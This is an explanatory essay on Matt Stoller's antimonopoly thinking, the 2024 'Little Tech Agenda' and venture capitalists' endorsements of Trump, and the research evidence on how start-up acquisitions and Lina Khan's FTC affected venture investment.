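# Matt Stoller on Silicon Valley's 2024 Turn to Trump and the "Little Tech" Agenda

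## Who Matt Stoller is and what "Little Tech" means

In July 2024 Elon Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and profit from the few that succeed. Andreessen and Horowitz run one of the best-known venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. They justified their choice as a defence of "Little Tech", their name for technology start-ups. Big Tech, by contrast, means the dominant technology companies, chiefly Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Matt Stoller, an American writer on monopoly, had also spent years attacking the dominant companies. But he praised the Biden administration's record on antitrust, the US law against monopolisation and against mergers that lessen competition, while the two investors objected to part of that record.

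### Stoller's career and his idea of monopoly

Stoller came to the subject through Congress, where he worked for a member of the House Financial Services Committee during the financial crisis. His current employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, credits him in its biography of him, *Matt Stoller*, with the provision that forced an outside audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. He later told ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition, that he and his colleagues had not known the country had been through such crises before, or that earlier politicians had fought over how to respond to them.

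He then advised the Senate Budget Committee, and in 2016 he joined Open Markets, an antimonopoly research group at the think tank New America. In 2017 Open Markets praised a European fine on Google, and soon afterwards New America asked the group to leave. In 2020 Stoller and other members of the group set up the American Economic Liberties Project, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher enforcement. He is its director of research and also writes BIG, a newsletter on monopoly and finance that had about 85,000 subscribers in 2023.

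Stoller has supported policies of both Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. In May 2024 he told the journalist Laura Flanders, in *Is 2024 the Year of Trust-Busting?*, that the first Trump administration had let Disney buy Fox but had also sued Google and Facebook. He thought the antimonopoly faction was much larger and more powerful under Biden. So party loyalty is a poor guide to his view of Silicon Valley's turn to Trump.

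Stoller's book *Goliath* (2019) is a history of the American fight over concentrated economic power. The closest it has to a hero is Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who fought the banks for decades, until younger Democrats removed him as chairman of the House Banking Committee in 1975. Stoller told ProMarket that Patman stood for the old idea that spreading property widely is the best protection against tyranny. Publishers Weekly found the book passionate but "ill-focused", and described its ideal as a postwar economy of independent farmers, family shops and mid-sized manufacturers.

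Stoller's central claim is that a monopoly is a form of government. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Ed Zitron, in *Matt Stoller Explains Monopolies*, that a monopoly is "effectively a private government over a market", though most people see it as a commercial matter. Whoever controls the market sets the prices and terms and decides who may buy and sell there. He gave the example of a plumber who feared Google more than the state. The state could fine him, but Google could put him out of business by dropping him from its maps or pushing him down its search results. Stoller applied the idea to elections in a later interview, America's Why Project's *How Monopoly Capitalism Challenges American Democracy*. He said a campaign has more reason to worry about Meta's rules than the Federal Election Commission's, because Meta's rules determine how it can reach voters.

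The analogy has limits, since Google cannot jail the plumber, and Stoller told Zitron that he did not want to overstate it because the United States is still a democracy. But it changes the test for a monopoly. The Chicago School, the free-market economists and lawyers whom Stoller blames for weakening antitrust from the 1970s on, asked whether a large company was efficient. They did not object to its size if it had grown by serving customers better. Stoller asks whether the people who depend on the company have an alternative. He thinks monopolies usually raise prices too, but he would object even to a cheap and efficient one, because it exposes people to what he calls "arbitrary coercion".

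The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Lina Khan chaired from 2021 to January 2025, enforce federal antitrust law by suing companies that monopolise and going to court to stop mergers. A company does not break the law just by being large. Stoller gave Zitron the example of someone who invents a new kind of widget, and so starts with the whole market but has done nothing wrong. The offence begins when the inventor tells distributors that they can have the widget only if they refuse to carry a rival's. Judge Amit Mehta found something close to this in August 2024, in a case the government had filed in 2020, when he ruled that Google had used contracts to keep rivals out of the search market. A ruling of that kind leads to a second trial over the remedy, which can range from rules of conduct to a break-up, and then to appeals.

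Stoller complains that officials barely used these laws in the decades before that. He told Flanders that the Justice Department brought no monopolisation case at all between 1998 and 2020. Three months later he told Zitron there had been "pretty much" none, and called the Google suit the first big one since the case against Microsoft. The weaker claim is safer, and it is enough to support his argument that for some twenty years a company's lawyers could tell its chief executive not to worry. Merger control had also weakened, and he saw it reviving under Biden. His examples were the successful challenge to the merger of the airlines JetBlue and Spirit, and a new willingness to treat a merged company's power over workers as a harm in itself.

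### The agenda of 5 July 2024

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz defined Little Tech as "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents." They argued that American technology, wealth and military strength reinforce one another, and that start-ups lead the way in technology. Start-ups, they wrote, face incumbents that have better-known brands, more customers and more money, and that use their political influence to obtain laws newcomers cannot cope with. Andreessen and Horowitz blamed this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, for monopolies and cartels in one market after another, and for the high prices of housing, health care and education.

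Stoller could agree with a fair amount of this, but he differs from the two investors on where monopoly comes from. They think the state creates it by writing rules that suit the incumbent, while he thinks it spread because the state stopped enforcing rules it already had. He does recognise that the government creates some monopolies. He told Zitron that the most obvious one in technology is VeriSign, the company that manages .com addresses under a government charter. But he proposed capping its prices or auctioning the contract every three years, which means more public control over the company.

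Andreessen and Horowitz went on to call bad government policy "the #1 threat" to start-ups, and gave six examples:

- Regulators were using investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency.
- Regulators were getting permission to treat artificial intelligence the same way.
- Regulators were pressing banks to cut off start-ups and founders they disliked.
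- Regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups.
- The government, as a customer for defence and intelligence technology, favoured large incumbents.
- The government proposed to tax unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not yet sold.

They named no agency, company or case, and they gave no reason to think that policy hurts start-ups more than the incumbents' money and customers do, which they had just listed as disadvantages. Their programme calls for less protective regulation in health care, education and housing, factories rebuilt around automation, new suppliers for the military, nuclear power and more skilled immigration. It ends with a government-wide effort to help "US technology companies", a phrase that includes Google as well as start-ups, succeed abroad against China and the European Union. It does not call for antitrust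 action against any Big Tech company.

Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with those in between, whatever their party or other views. The political scientist Dave Karpf reports in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) that most of the nearly $50 million their firm had put into politics so far went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). Fairshake had spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, in their primaries. Up to that point, the firm had defended the cryptocurrency industry much more than start-ups at large.

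### Who counts as Little Tech

The one-line definition sets no limit of size, age or ownership, so it helps to try it on some cases.

Two founders with a laptop each are plainly Little Tech, but few of the six grievances affect them. Hetzner reports in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that the proposed tax had a threshold of $100 million. Andreessen replied that a founder can pass that threshold on paper, after investors value the company highly, without having the cash to pay. That is a real difficulty for a founder who has already done very well, but two people writing scheduling software for dentists are a long way from it. The complaints about regulators also hardly concern founders outside crypto and AI.

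The crypto exchange Coinbase is in a16z's portfolio, as Fortune (2024) noted, and so is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI was already close to Microsoft, as Axios pointed out in *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump*. Both companies are worth billions, and they might count as Little Tech only by comparison with the Big Tech incumbents. Andreessen and Horowitz's own examples of the start-up tradition run from Edison and Ford through Lockheed to SpaceX and Tesla. Lockheed is now the kind of defence incumbent they complain about, and Stoller, talking to ProMarket, listed it among the companies whose managers informally run the country. Andreessen and Horowitz accept that dominant companies begin as start-ups and later try to keep new competitors out, but they do not say when a start-up becomes an incumbent.

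Stoller's framework does not depend on that line, because a start-up can also coerce. He told Zitron that Amazon killed its rivals by selling below cost for as long as Wall Street would lend to it, and that Uber "did something similar". Uber was a venture-funded start-up at the time.

a16z itself is an investment firm, founded in 2009, and isn't a start-up under any reading of the definition. According to Fortune, its crypto arm alone amounted to $7.6 billion in May 2024. Andreessen sat on Meta's board at the time of the endorsement, so one of Little Tech's two champions helped to govern a Big Tech company. Yet the agenda warns that the tax would kill start-ups "and the venture capital industry that funds them", so its defence of start-ups extends to their investors. This need not be bad faith, since people who own shares in start-ups do want start-ups to prosper. But a founder may be content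 to run an independent company for life, while a fund eventually needs an exit, meaning the sale of its stake, usually when a bigger company buys the start-up or when the start-up lists on a stock market.

In a later statement on AI, a16z stretched Little Tech to mean "small businesses and startups". This makes it sound more like the people antimonopoly writers defend, so the difference is easier to miss. Stacy Mitchell, co-director of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, who appeared with Stoller in the Flanders interview, listed such people as small business owners, farmers, ranchers and pharmacists. In the Zitron interview, Stoller described a main street of ten shops that Walmart replaces with one store. The shopkeepers cannot get goods at Walmart's prices, and the workers can no longer play one employer off against another. A butcher on that street wants to stay in business and isn't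 planning an exit.

In the America's Why interview, Stoller said such proprietors need protection from "dominant financiers" as well as from monopolists. He did not mention venture capital there, but he had come much closer to the subject when he spoke with ProMarket, when *Goliath* was new. In 1933, congressional investigators had found a list of powerful people to whom the bank J.P. Morgan gave special favours. Stoller guessed that a list of the early investors in Uber, or in any hot start-up of the previous fifteen years, would look similar.

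### July 2024: endorsements, pledges and money

The endorsements came days after the agenda. On 13 July a gunman wounded Trump at a rally, and within minutes Musk endorsed him on X, as Ma reported in *Elon Musk endorses Trump after shooting at campaign rally* (2024). On 15 July Trump chose as his running mate JD Vance, a senator and former venture capitalist who had praised Khan's work at the FTC. On 16 July Horowitz and Andreessen released *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), a podcast in which they compared the two candidates' policies for start-ups and endorsed Trump. Hetzner noted that they did not discuss Vance. Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate and withdrew five days later.

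Early reports described donations that had been planned or promised but not yet made. On the day of the podcast, Chapman and Allison, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (2024), reported only that Andreessen and Horowitz planned to give their own money and had not yet decided to whom. The same article reported that Musk had promised $45 million a month. Musk denied this within a week, and NBC New York quoted him as saying he was giving "at a much lower level".

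Filings released in October showed that Musk had given $75 million to his own America PAC between July and September, or $25 million a month, according to Morris in *Elon Musk dropped $75 million to elect Trump* (2024). His spending then rose. Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, took their total from the year-end filings. That total is more than he would have given by election day under the pledge he had disowned, though it includes spending on other Republicans.

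Andreessen and Horowitz gave far less. Each put $2.5 million into a pro-Trump super PAC, Right for America, and Andreessen gave another $844,600 to the campaign and the Republican Party, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). Together they gave about $5.8 million, while their firm had already given $44 million to Fairshake, according to Chapman and Allison. In early October Horowitz told his staff in a memo that he and his wife would also make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, the new Democratic candidate and an old friend. He wrote that the firm's position would stay the same because Harris had not yet said what her technology policy would be, according to Carson and McBride's *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (2024). The donation to Harris did not appear in the filings Bloomberg reviewed in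 the middle of that month.

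## Why technology investors backed Trump, according to Stoller and others

Stoller wrote about the endorsements two days after the podcast, in an essay mainly about JD Vance. The night before, Vance had told the Republican convention that the party was "done catering to Wall Street". In *Can J.D. Vance's Populist Crusade Succeed?* (2024), Stoller counted Vance among the younger conservatives who see libertarianism as "a cover for private rule", which is close to Stoller's own view of monopoly. He also called Vance "THE leader of the post-financial crisis Republican generation", according to Jacobin's *J. D. Vance Is Summoning the John Birch Society* (2024).

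The blogger Tony Wikrent reprinted Stoller's passages on the investors in *Week-end Wrap* (Wikrent 2024). Stoller wrote there that Musk, Andreessen and the crypto world were "aligned in their own ways with Vance", though the extent "isn't wholly clear". He told readers to take the investors' arguments seriously, and summarized their case for Trump as a belief that Biden was "an existential threat to the status quo". That wording is Stoller's and slightly skews their case, because Andreessen and Horowitz present start-ups as challengers of the status quo, while Stoller presents the two men as its defenders. But he agreed with them that Biden had made major changes, and he welcomed those changes.

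Five days later Stoller (2024), in *What Would Kamala Harris Do About Corporate Power?*, turned to the Democrats. He did not mention Andreessen, Horowitz or Musk, but he said much more about who wanted Biden's policy to end. Read together, the two essays support an argument in four steps. Stoller never set it out this way, and parts of it are inference:

- **Biden's agencies threatened concentrated business.** Stoller says this outright. He lists suits against Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Ticketmaster, a ban on non-compete agreements (which stop workers from joining a rival) and limits on private equity in health care.
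- **Financiers in both parties wanted the threat removed.** He says so of the Democrats. Executives from Blackstone, Lazard, Evercore and other firms were lining up to help Harris, and he called them "the core institutional actors who want more mergers and acquisitions". Of Andreessen and Horowitz he says only that they saw Biden as a threat. It is an inference that they wanted weaker merger control.
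- **The Republican ticket joined such donors to an antimonopoly running mate.** He says that Vance was "explicit in his anti-monopoly and pro-nationalist vision" and that the investors were paying for Trump's campaign.
- **Republican policy on monopoly was therefore open to dispute.** He wrote that Vance's fight was also "within the Republican Party". He did not say that Vance would have to fight his own donors.

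In the essays, Stoller stops short of saying that Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump to get rid of Khan. That explanation would fit his outlook, but it comes from Karpf, who argued that so much of Silicon Valley had embraced Trump mainly because its leaders had spent three and a half years facing Khan's FTC.

Stoller says even less about Musk. He mentions Musk as one of the founders of PayPal, and calls the company's former staff one of Vance's "core influences". He also mentions Musk in the remark about alignment. A search of Stoller's essays, interviews and posts from these months found no separate explanation of Musk's choice, though it did not cover everything Stoller published. Musk runs large companies and isn't mainly a venture capitalist, so an explanation of Andreessen and Horowitz's choice may not apply to him.

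Stoller's argument about Vance has had critics. *The phony populism of JD Vance*, in Public Notice, argues that Vance wanted to break up Google because he thought it favoured progressives, not because he objected to concentrated power. Stoller's evidence on this point is a speech and some conference remarks, which can't settle what Vance would do in office. But Vance's motive may not matter much to the argument, since Google would still be broken up even if he acted out of spite.

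Supporting such a candidate may also have suited start-up investors' interests. Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist*, noted the apparent paradox that Vance wanted to rein in Big Tech but was sceptical of regulating AI. Both positions suit someone who owns shares in Google's would-be rivals. Reining in Big Tech conflicts with that person's interests when it means blocking mergers, because they may hope to sell those shares to Google.

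Trump's first appointments did not settle the dispute. Reason's *Trump Is Coming for Tech Companies* reported that he voiced support for "Little Tech" in his statement naming Gail Slater to run the Justice Department's antitrust division. But Andrew Ferguson, his choice to chair the FTC, had offered to "stop Lina Khan's war on mergers". The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Cementing the antitrust revolution* (2024) mocked Stoller over Ferguson's selection.

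### The reasons the investors gave

Andreessen and Horowitz explained their reasons for backing Trump at length on their podcast before the election, comparing the candidates mainly on crypto, AI and tax rather than mergers. "For little tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said, according to Fortune (2024).

Crypto was the most concrete grievance. The Securities and Exchange Commission held that most crypto tokens are securities, like shares, and that anyone who issues or trades them has to register. It had sued Coinbase, one of a16z's investments, on that basis. In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*, the political scientist Henry Farrell suggested that crypto mattered so much to a16z because venture funds want to own part of a company that may one day dominate its industry. That is hard in AI, because start-ups can't afford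 to train the largest models and have to depend on companies that can. Crypto had no such incumbents, so a16z increased its commitment to it. Farrell thought this also gave the firm a reason to want OpenAI to be less powerful, which is harder to believe because a16z was an investor in OpenAI.

The investors' worry about AI came partly from what had happened in crypto, which Andreessen called "the foreshadowing of what's gonna happen in AI".

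The proposed tax on unrealised gains would have affected investors as well as founders, since a venture capitalist's gains can remain unrealised for years before an exit. But the industry's objection to taxing capital gains was an old one, and Farrell points out that the early chip companies first went to Washington to fight such taxes. The proposal is therefore a plausible reason to oppose Biden, but a poor explanation of why investors who had tolerated Democrats for decades broke with them in 2024.

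These complaints rested on the agenda's theory of American power. In Stoller's summary, the theory was that the United States won the Second World War because private inventors such as Ford and Edison, rather than the government, had supplied better technology. Wikrent objected that a federal board had decided which factories switched to war work and who got scarce materials, and that federal research programmes had paid for the first computers. Silicon Valley's own history supports his objection. Farrell recalls that Lockheed's missile business was the Valley's biggest employer for decades, and that Fairchild Semiconductor sold its silicon chips to NASA. This history does not show that the crypto rules were good, but it weakens the claim that the government mostly gets in the way. Andreessen and Horowitz were themselves asking the government to buy more from start-ups.

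After the election Andreessen gave more personal reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that he complained to the podcaster Joe Rogan of the Biden administration's "soft totalitarianism" and said he had dropped off some Silicon Valley guest lists for leaving the Democrats. In an interview with The Free Press he accused the administration of "seething contempt" for tech. He said there had once been an understanding, which he called "the deal", that a founder could build a company, get rich, give the money away and vote Democratic, and in return politicians and the press would treat him as a benefactor. *Big Tech's Big Bet on Trump*, a New York Times podcast, begins its account of his conversion with this deal. Andreessen thought the Democrats had broken it. In January 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat, in *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, that "the kids turned on capitalism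 in a very fundamental way".

Andreessen's voting record only partly supports this account. According to The Free Press, he supported every Democratic nominee from 1996 to 2016 except in 2012, when he backed the Republican Mitt Romney. So he had already left the Democrats once, years before Biden's regulators took office. The timing is also a reason for caution. In July, a16z had promised to stay out of political fights that did not directly concern Little Tech. The interviews about contempt and dinner parties came after Trump had won, when Andreessen was recommending people for jobs in the new government. He may still have felt this way in July but not said so, because people often give their more respectable reasons first, and harm to start-ups from a tax is a more respectable reason than a lack of dinner invitations.

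### Self-interest, a crisis of ideas, or power over workers

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called the endorsements "a narrow expression of naked self-interest". Andreessen himself had said of his firm's advocacy for Little Tech that "obviously there's self-interest", in a conversation that Farrell quotes. He and Horowitz also agreed in principle with parts of Biden's antitrust policy in that conversation, though they doubted its execution. If they meant it, antitrust was not their main complaint.

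Stoller also attributes the investors' support for Trump to self-interest, but of a broader kind than an interest in particular holdings, such as a stake in Coinbase. He describes an interest in a whole way of doing business, in which companies merge freely and financiers expect little trouble from the state. A politician could satisfy an interest in particular holdings with a single policy change, but not this broader one.

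There is decent evidence for the narrow version. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the early backers of America PAC, the committee Musk later funded, included the Winklevoss twins, who founded a crypto exchange, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir. Fortune (2024) said the glib answer to what venture capitalists saw in Vance was "a lot of money", and pointed to their stakes in crypto. But it added that Biden's antitrust policy had slowed the acquisitions they profit from, which is closer to Stoller's explanation. a16z's later spending also looks narrow. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political money, found that the firm was dividing its spending between crypto and AI committees in the 2026 elections.

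Farrell thinks that interests alone can't explain the turn, because people have to work out what their interests are. After the election he developed this into a hypothesis, which the writer John Ganz quotes at length in Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*. The hypothesis, which draws on the political economist Mark Blyth, is that in stable times people learn from institutions who their allies are and what they stand to gain. In a crisis people no longer know these things, and someone with a ready diagnosis can persuade them to see their interests differently and join a new coalition. Farrell sees two such crises at once, each involving a belief that the old alliance between Silicon Valley and the Democrats had depended on. The Democrats lost faith in neoliberalism, the free-market consensus of the previous decades, and Silicon Valley lost faith in what the political scientist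 Kevin Munger calls the "Palo Alto Consensus", roughly the belief that its software would make the world freer.

Stoller would probably like Farrell's hypothesis, because he explains the rise of monopoly in much the same way. He told Zitron that it came from "bad ideas taking over", not from corporations seizing power. The weakness of Farrell's hypothesis is that it fits almost any outcome. If a crisis makes interests malleable, the hypothesis can explain both the investors who moved to Trump and those who did not. It needs evidence of which ideas reached which investors, and when.

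The economist Paul Krugman puts more weight on wounded pride. Gallup's polling shows that public admiration for the tech industry peaked around 2015 or 2016. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, Krugman argued that the industry's leaders had real reason to fear regulation after that. He thinks their outrage was sincere but also served as a warning to politicians. This fits Andreessen's "deal" well, but it doesn't explain why only some leaders turned to Trump when the whole industry had lost that admiration.

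Ganz thinks the fight was over power at work. He sees a small group of tech capitalists trying to take back control from their professional and managerial staff, who had begun to form unions and bring left-wing politics into the office. His main example is Twitter, where Musk laid off the managerial layer and took control of content. He considers the planned cuts to the federal civil service part of the same campaign.

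Musk plays a larger part in this account than in Stoller's. The account explains Andreessen's complaint about "the kids", but it fits the rest of what Andreessen and Horowitz wrote less well. Ganz says this faction does not worry about immigration restrictions because it wants to do without much of its workforce, yet the Little Tech agenda includes a call for more skilled immigration. The agenda also contains nothing on unions or activist staff, though investors courting public support might well leave that out.

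### The donors who stayed with Harris

All these explanations must account for the fact that most of the industry did not shift to Trump. Ganz notes that tech was still one of the sectors most loyal to the Democrats. Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Ron Conway announced his support for Harris on 31 July, and that he and other signatories called themselves "pro-business" and "pro-entrepreneurship". These investors faced the same FTC and the same proposed tax as Andreessen and Horowitz.

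Some Harris donors disliked Khan at least as much as Trump's backers did. The Nation (2024) noted that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the media billionaire Barry Diller had said publicly that they hoped Harris would replace her. They stayed with Harris partly because they thought they could get what they wanted without Trump. Anonymous donors told the Financial Times that Harris would drop Khan, according to an article reposted by Occupy SF.

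Stoller's essay shows why investors could doubt that Harris would keep Biden's policy toward big technology companies. Her brother-in-law and close adviser, Tony West, was Uber's chief lawyer. Another informal adviser, Karen Dunn, was defending Google against the Biden administration's suit over online advertising. Harris had taken no action against the big technology companies as attorney general of California, and Stoller called her a "Democratic normie" who went along with whatever her party thought at the time. He wrote that, if forced to bet, he would be "more pessimistic than not". Still, he thought she might keep Biden's policy to please Congress and the unions, and he doubted that any president could fully return to Obama-era policy, since state attorneys general could carry on many of the lawsuits. NOTUS's *‘The Question We’re All Trying to Figure Out’* reported that she talked little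 in her campaign about the administration's wins against corporate power.

Vance, on the other side, had praised Khan. One New York dealmaker told the Financial Times that Wall Street would be "begging for the return of Lina Khan" after two months of a Trump-Vance administration. So an investor who cared only about mergers had at least as much reason to choose Harris as Trump, and probably more. This counts against the strongest versions of the antitrust explanation, including Karpf's. Dislike of Khan can explain why a donor was unhappy with Biden, but it can't by itself explain why he backed Trump when others with the same complaint did not. Some donors probably also refused to back Trump for reasons unrelated to business.

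The candidates differed much more clearly on crypto, at least at first. Trump had promised to be the crypto president. When Harris replaced Biden, her advisers approached leading crypto companies, and her softer line won over some investors within two weeks, as one would expect if they cared mainly about crypto. Horowitz moved only partway toward her, promising a personal donation. Andreessen stayed with Trump, perhaps because he wanted more than friendly signals or because crypto was never his only reason.

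One could distinguish these possibilities by comparing investors with similar crypto holdings who chose different candidates. If holdings predict the choice, Thompson is right. If they don't, the next step is to check whether the investors who left had fought with their own staff, as Ganz would expect. Private messages from before 2021 would show whether Andreessen felt the deal was broken before Biden's regulators arrived, and his requests to Trump's transition team would show which grievance came first. In July 2024, Farrell knew of no good research that examined the investors' finances and ideology together.

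## The dispute over start-up acquisitions and Lina Khan's FTC

Of the six complaints in the Little Tech agenda, the one about acquisitions put Andreessen and Horowitz most directly at odds with Lina Khan. They wrote that regulators were "punitively blocking" start-ups from selling themselves to big companies, but did not elaborate. Reid Hoffman, a Democratic investor who had given $7 million to the leading super PAC behind Harris, argued the point at greater length that summer. In July 2024 he told CNN that he hoped Harris would replace Khan, saying that "antitrust is fine" but "waging war is not".

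In the early 1990s, about 70% of venture funds' exits were stock-market listings, but by 2024 about 90% were acquisitions, according to *The Wrath at Khan* (Beam, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024). Large companies are the most likely to pay a high price for a start-up. The argument against strict merger control is that if regulators block some of these purchases, or make them slow and uncertain, start-ups have fewer bidders and can expect a lower price. Investors who expect lower returns then invest less. Hoffman said this would "quell investment" and so hold back new competitors, which on his account means that strict merger control protects the companies it is meant to restrain.

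Hoffman had other reasons to dislike Khan. He sat on the board of Microsoft, whose $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard the FTC had tried and failed to stop. The agency was also investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI company he had co-founded. These ties may explain why he spoke up, but they don't make the argument wrong.

In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz warn that incumbents want to "strangle startup competition in the cradle", but they also want regulators to let these same companies buy start-ups.

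### Why a sale might harm competition

Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, thought that large technology companies were buying start-ups to get rid of future rivals. In *No Exit*, Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) call this belief arguably well founded but criticize some of its results. The economist John Kwoka, who has advised the FTC, told Beam and colleagues that the highest bidder for a new idea will always be "the company that feels most threatened by it". A monopolist usually earns more than two competitors would together, so it can outbid everyone else for a would-be rival and still profit. Part of the high price that investors want to protect may therefore be a share of the monopoly's future profits.

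Sometimes the buyer shuts down the start-up's product on purpose. One well-known study estimated that about 6% of acquisitions in the drug industry were "killer acquisitions" of this kind. Buyers can also shut products down without having planned to. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues that many buyers don't know how to use the new technology without hurting their main business. Twitter, for example, bought the video app Vine and then closed it. Tim Wu, Biden's former antitrust adviser, worries that founders who expect to sell to Google will build products that complement Google's instead of trying to replace them.

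A search of Stoller's writing, which did not cover his whole newsletter, found no statement specifically about start-up acquisitions. His test for a monopoly is whether the people who depend on a company have an alternative, which leads to a similar conclusion to Khan's argument. When that company buys a start-up, those people have one fewer alternative, even if the founders, investors and buyer are all happy with the deal.

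Some investors agreed with Khan. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that a founder who wants to sell is better off with five possible buyers than with one or two. If antitrust keeps more large companies in the market, it could raise the price of a start-up.

Invented numbers can illustrate Hoffman's side of the dispute. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of growing into an independent company worth $2 billion, a 40% chance of selling for $300 million, and a 50% chance of failing and being worth nothing. Its expected value is $200 million from the first outcome plus $120 million from the second, or $320 million. If a stricter merger policy deters the richest bidders and the sale price falls to $200 million, the expected value drops to $280 million.

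But the policy may also weaken the incumbents, so that more start-ups survive on their own. If the chance of staying independent rises to 13% and the chance of a sale falls to 37%, the expected value rises to $334 million, even with the lower sale price. Each percentage point that moves from sale to independence adds $18 million, so a shift of just over two points would offset the $40 million loss.

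The answer also depends on how long investors can wait. Suppose succeeding independently takes five years longer than selling, and the fund requires a 15% compound annual return. The $2 billion is then worth about $1 billion to the fund, and the three expected values become roughly $219 million, $179 million and $203 million. The fund loses from the stricter policy even though the start-up is more likely to succeed alone. Venture funds have to return money to their own investors, so they could sincerely oppose a policy that produced more independent companies.

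### What economists have found

Nobody has measured the two quantities that matter most in this example, the fall in sale prices and the change in a start-up's chances of succeeding independently. Jing notes in ProMarket that researchers know little about what happens to start-ups after a purchase falls through. Most existing studies examine funding for similar start-ups after a completed purchase. Venture funds have the best data, and Jing suggests that they fund independent research using it.

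The best-known evidence for Khan's side is *Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020), which examines the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. For each purchase, the paper identifies start-ups with similar business descriptions and measures their share of all venture investment in software. This share fell by over 40% in the three years after a purchase. In a wider comparison, the decline was about three times as large as after big software acquisitions by other buyers.

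Their explanation depends on how early adopters behave. If app makers expect a dominant platform to buy a new one, they have little reason to adapt their apps to the new platform, because the buyer will soon build its best features into its own system. With few apps, the new platform attracts few users, so it is worth less on its own and the dominant platform can buy it cheaply. Investors foresee this and avoid funding new platforms.

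Nine purchases are a small sample, and large companies may buy when a field is already near its peak. The number of funding deals was already falling before the purchases, though it fell faster afterwards. Zingales and colleagues thought it was premature to base merger policy on their results. They were more confident about interoperability, which means letting the users of one platform reach the users of another.

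Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found the opposite. They compared the surroundings of 2,023 American ventures that were sold between 2014 and 2016 with those of similar ventures that stayed independent. After a sale, average venture investment in neighbouring businesses tripled, and a new start-up's probability of raising money rose by almost 7%. The tripling is a surprisingly large response to one sale, so the exact figure deserves some caution. They think a sale signals to investors that a field is promising. Purchases by the five Big Tech companies did not have a significantly different effect from other purchases. Jin and Wagman have consulted for companies that the study covers, and Jin spent a year at Amazon, though both have also worked at the FTC.

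The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that the five big companies made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020. If the share was similar in their sample, the sample contained about thirty such purchases, a small number for detecting a difference. Ordinary sales could encourage investment while the largest purchases by dominant platforms discourage it.

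*Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets* (Eisfeld, 2025) gives this compromise some support. Eisfeld modeled how companies decide to enter markets for business software, fitted the model to data and simulated different merger rules. In her simulations, banning all purchases of venture-funded start-ups reduced entry by about 16% in the average market, while blocking only incumbents' high-priced purchases raised it slightly. If she is right, Hoffman's argument works against a blanket ban, but not against a policy aimed at a few expensive deals.

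Merger control is only one part of antitrust. In 2013 the Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices to save money. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (Zhang, 2023) uses the closures as a natural experiment. Start-ups that ended up further from an office received 17% less venture money a year than others and were less likely to list on a stock market. The offices mainly pursued cartels and abuses by dominant companies, so the study is limited evidence on blocking mergers, but it suggests that investors can lose when officials stop policing incumbents' other conduct.

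Evidence from China suggests the opposite. Platform Papers' *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* compares industries with many ties to the big Chinese platforms to industries without them, before and after new antitrust guidelines in 2021. Investment in the exposed industries fell by about 23% relative to the rest, and the entry of new firms fell by about 17%. But the guidelines came during a much wider government campaign against Chinese technology companies, which investors may have feared more than the guidelines.

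### What the agencies did under Biden

The FTC and the Justice Department challenged three start-up acquisitions between 2012 and 2019 and fourteen between 2020 and 2023, by the count of Broughman and colleagues. The increase isn't all due to Khan, because the later period includes the last year of Trump's first term and the count includes Justice Department challenges. Even in the later period, the agencies challenged perhaps one sale in two hundred, given the nearly 700 American ventures sold each year in Jin's data.

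Khan and Kanter probably had a larger effect on which deals companies dared to propose. They settled fewer cases and made merger reviews longer and more expensive. In July 2022 the FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. One investor quoted in Fortune (2022) said that blocking such a small purchase in so new a field "endangers the whole venture model". The FTC lost in court, but would-be buyers had seen that even a small deal might lead to a lawsuit. Lawsuits or credible threats of them ended several other planned purchases, including Adobe's of the design company Figma and Google's first attempt to buy the security company Wiz.

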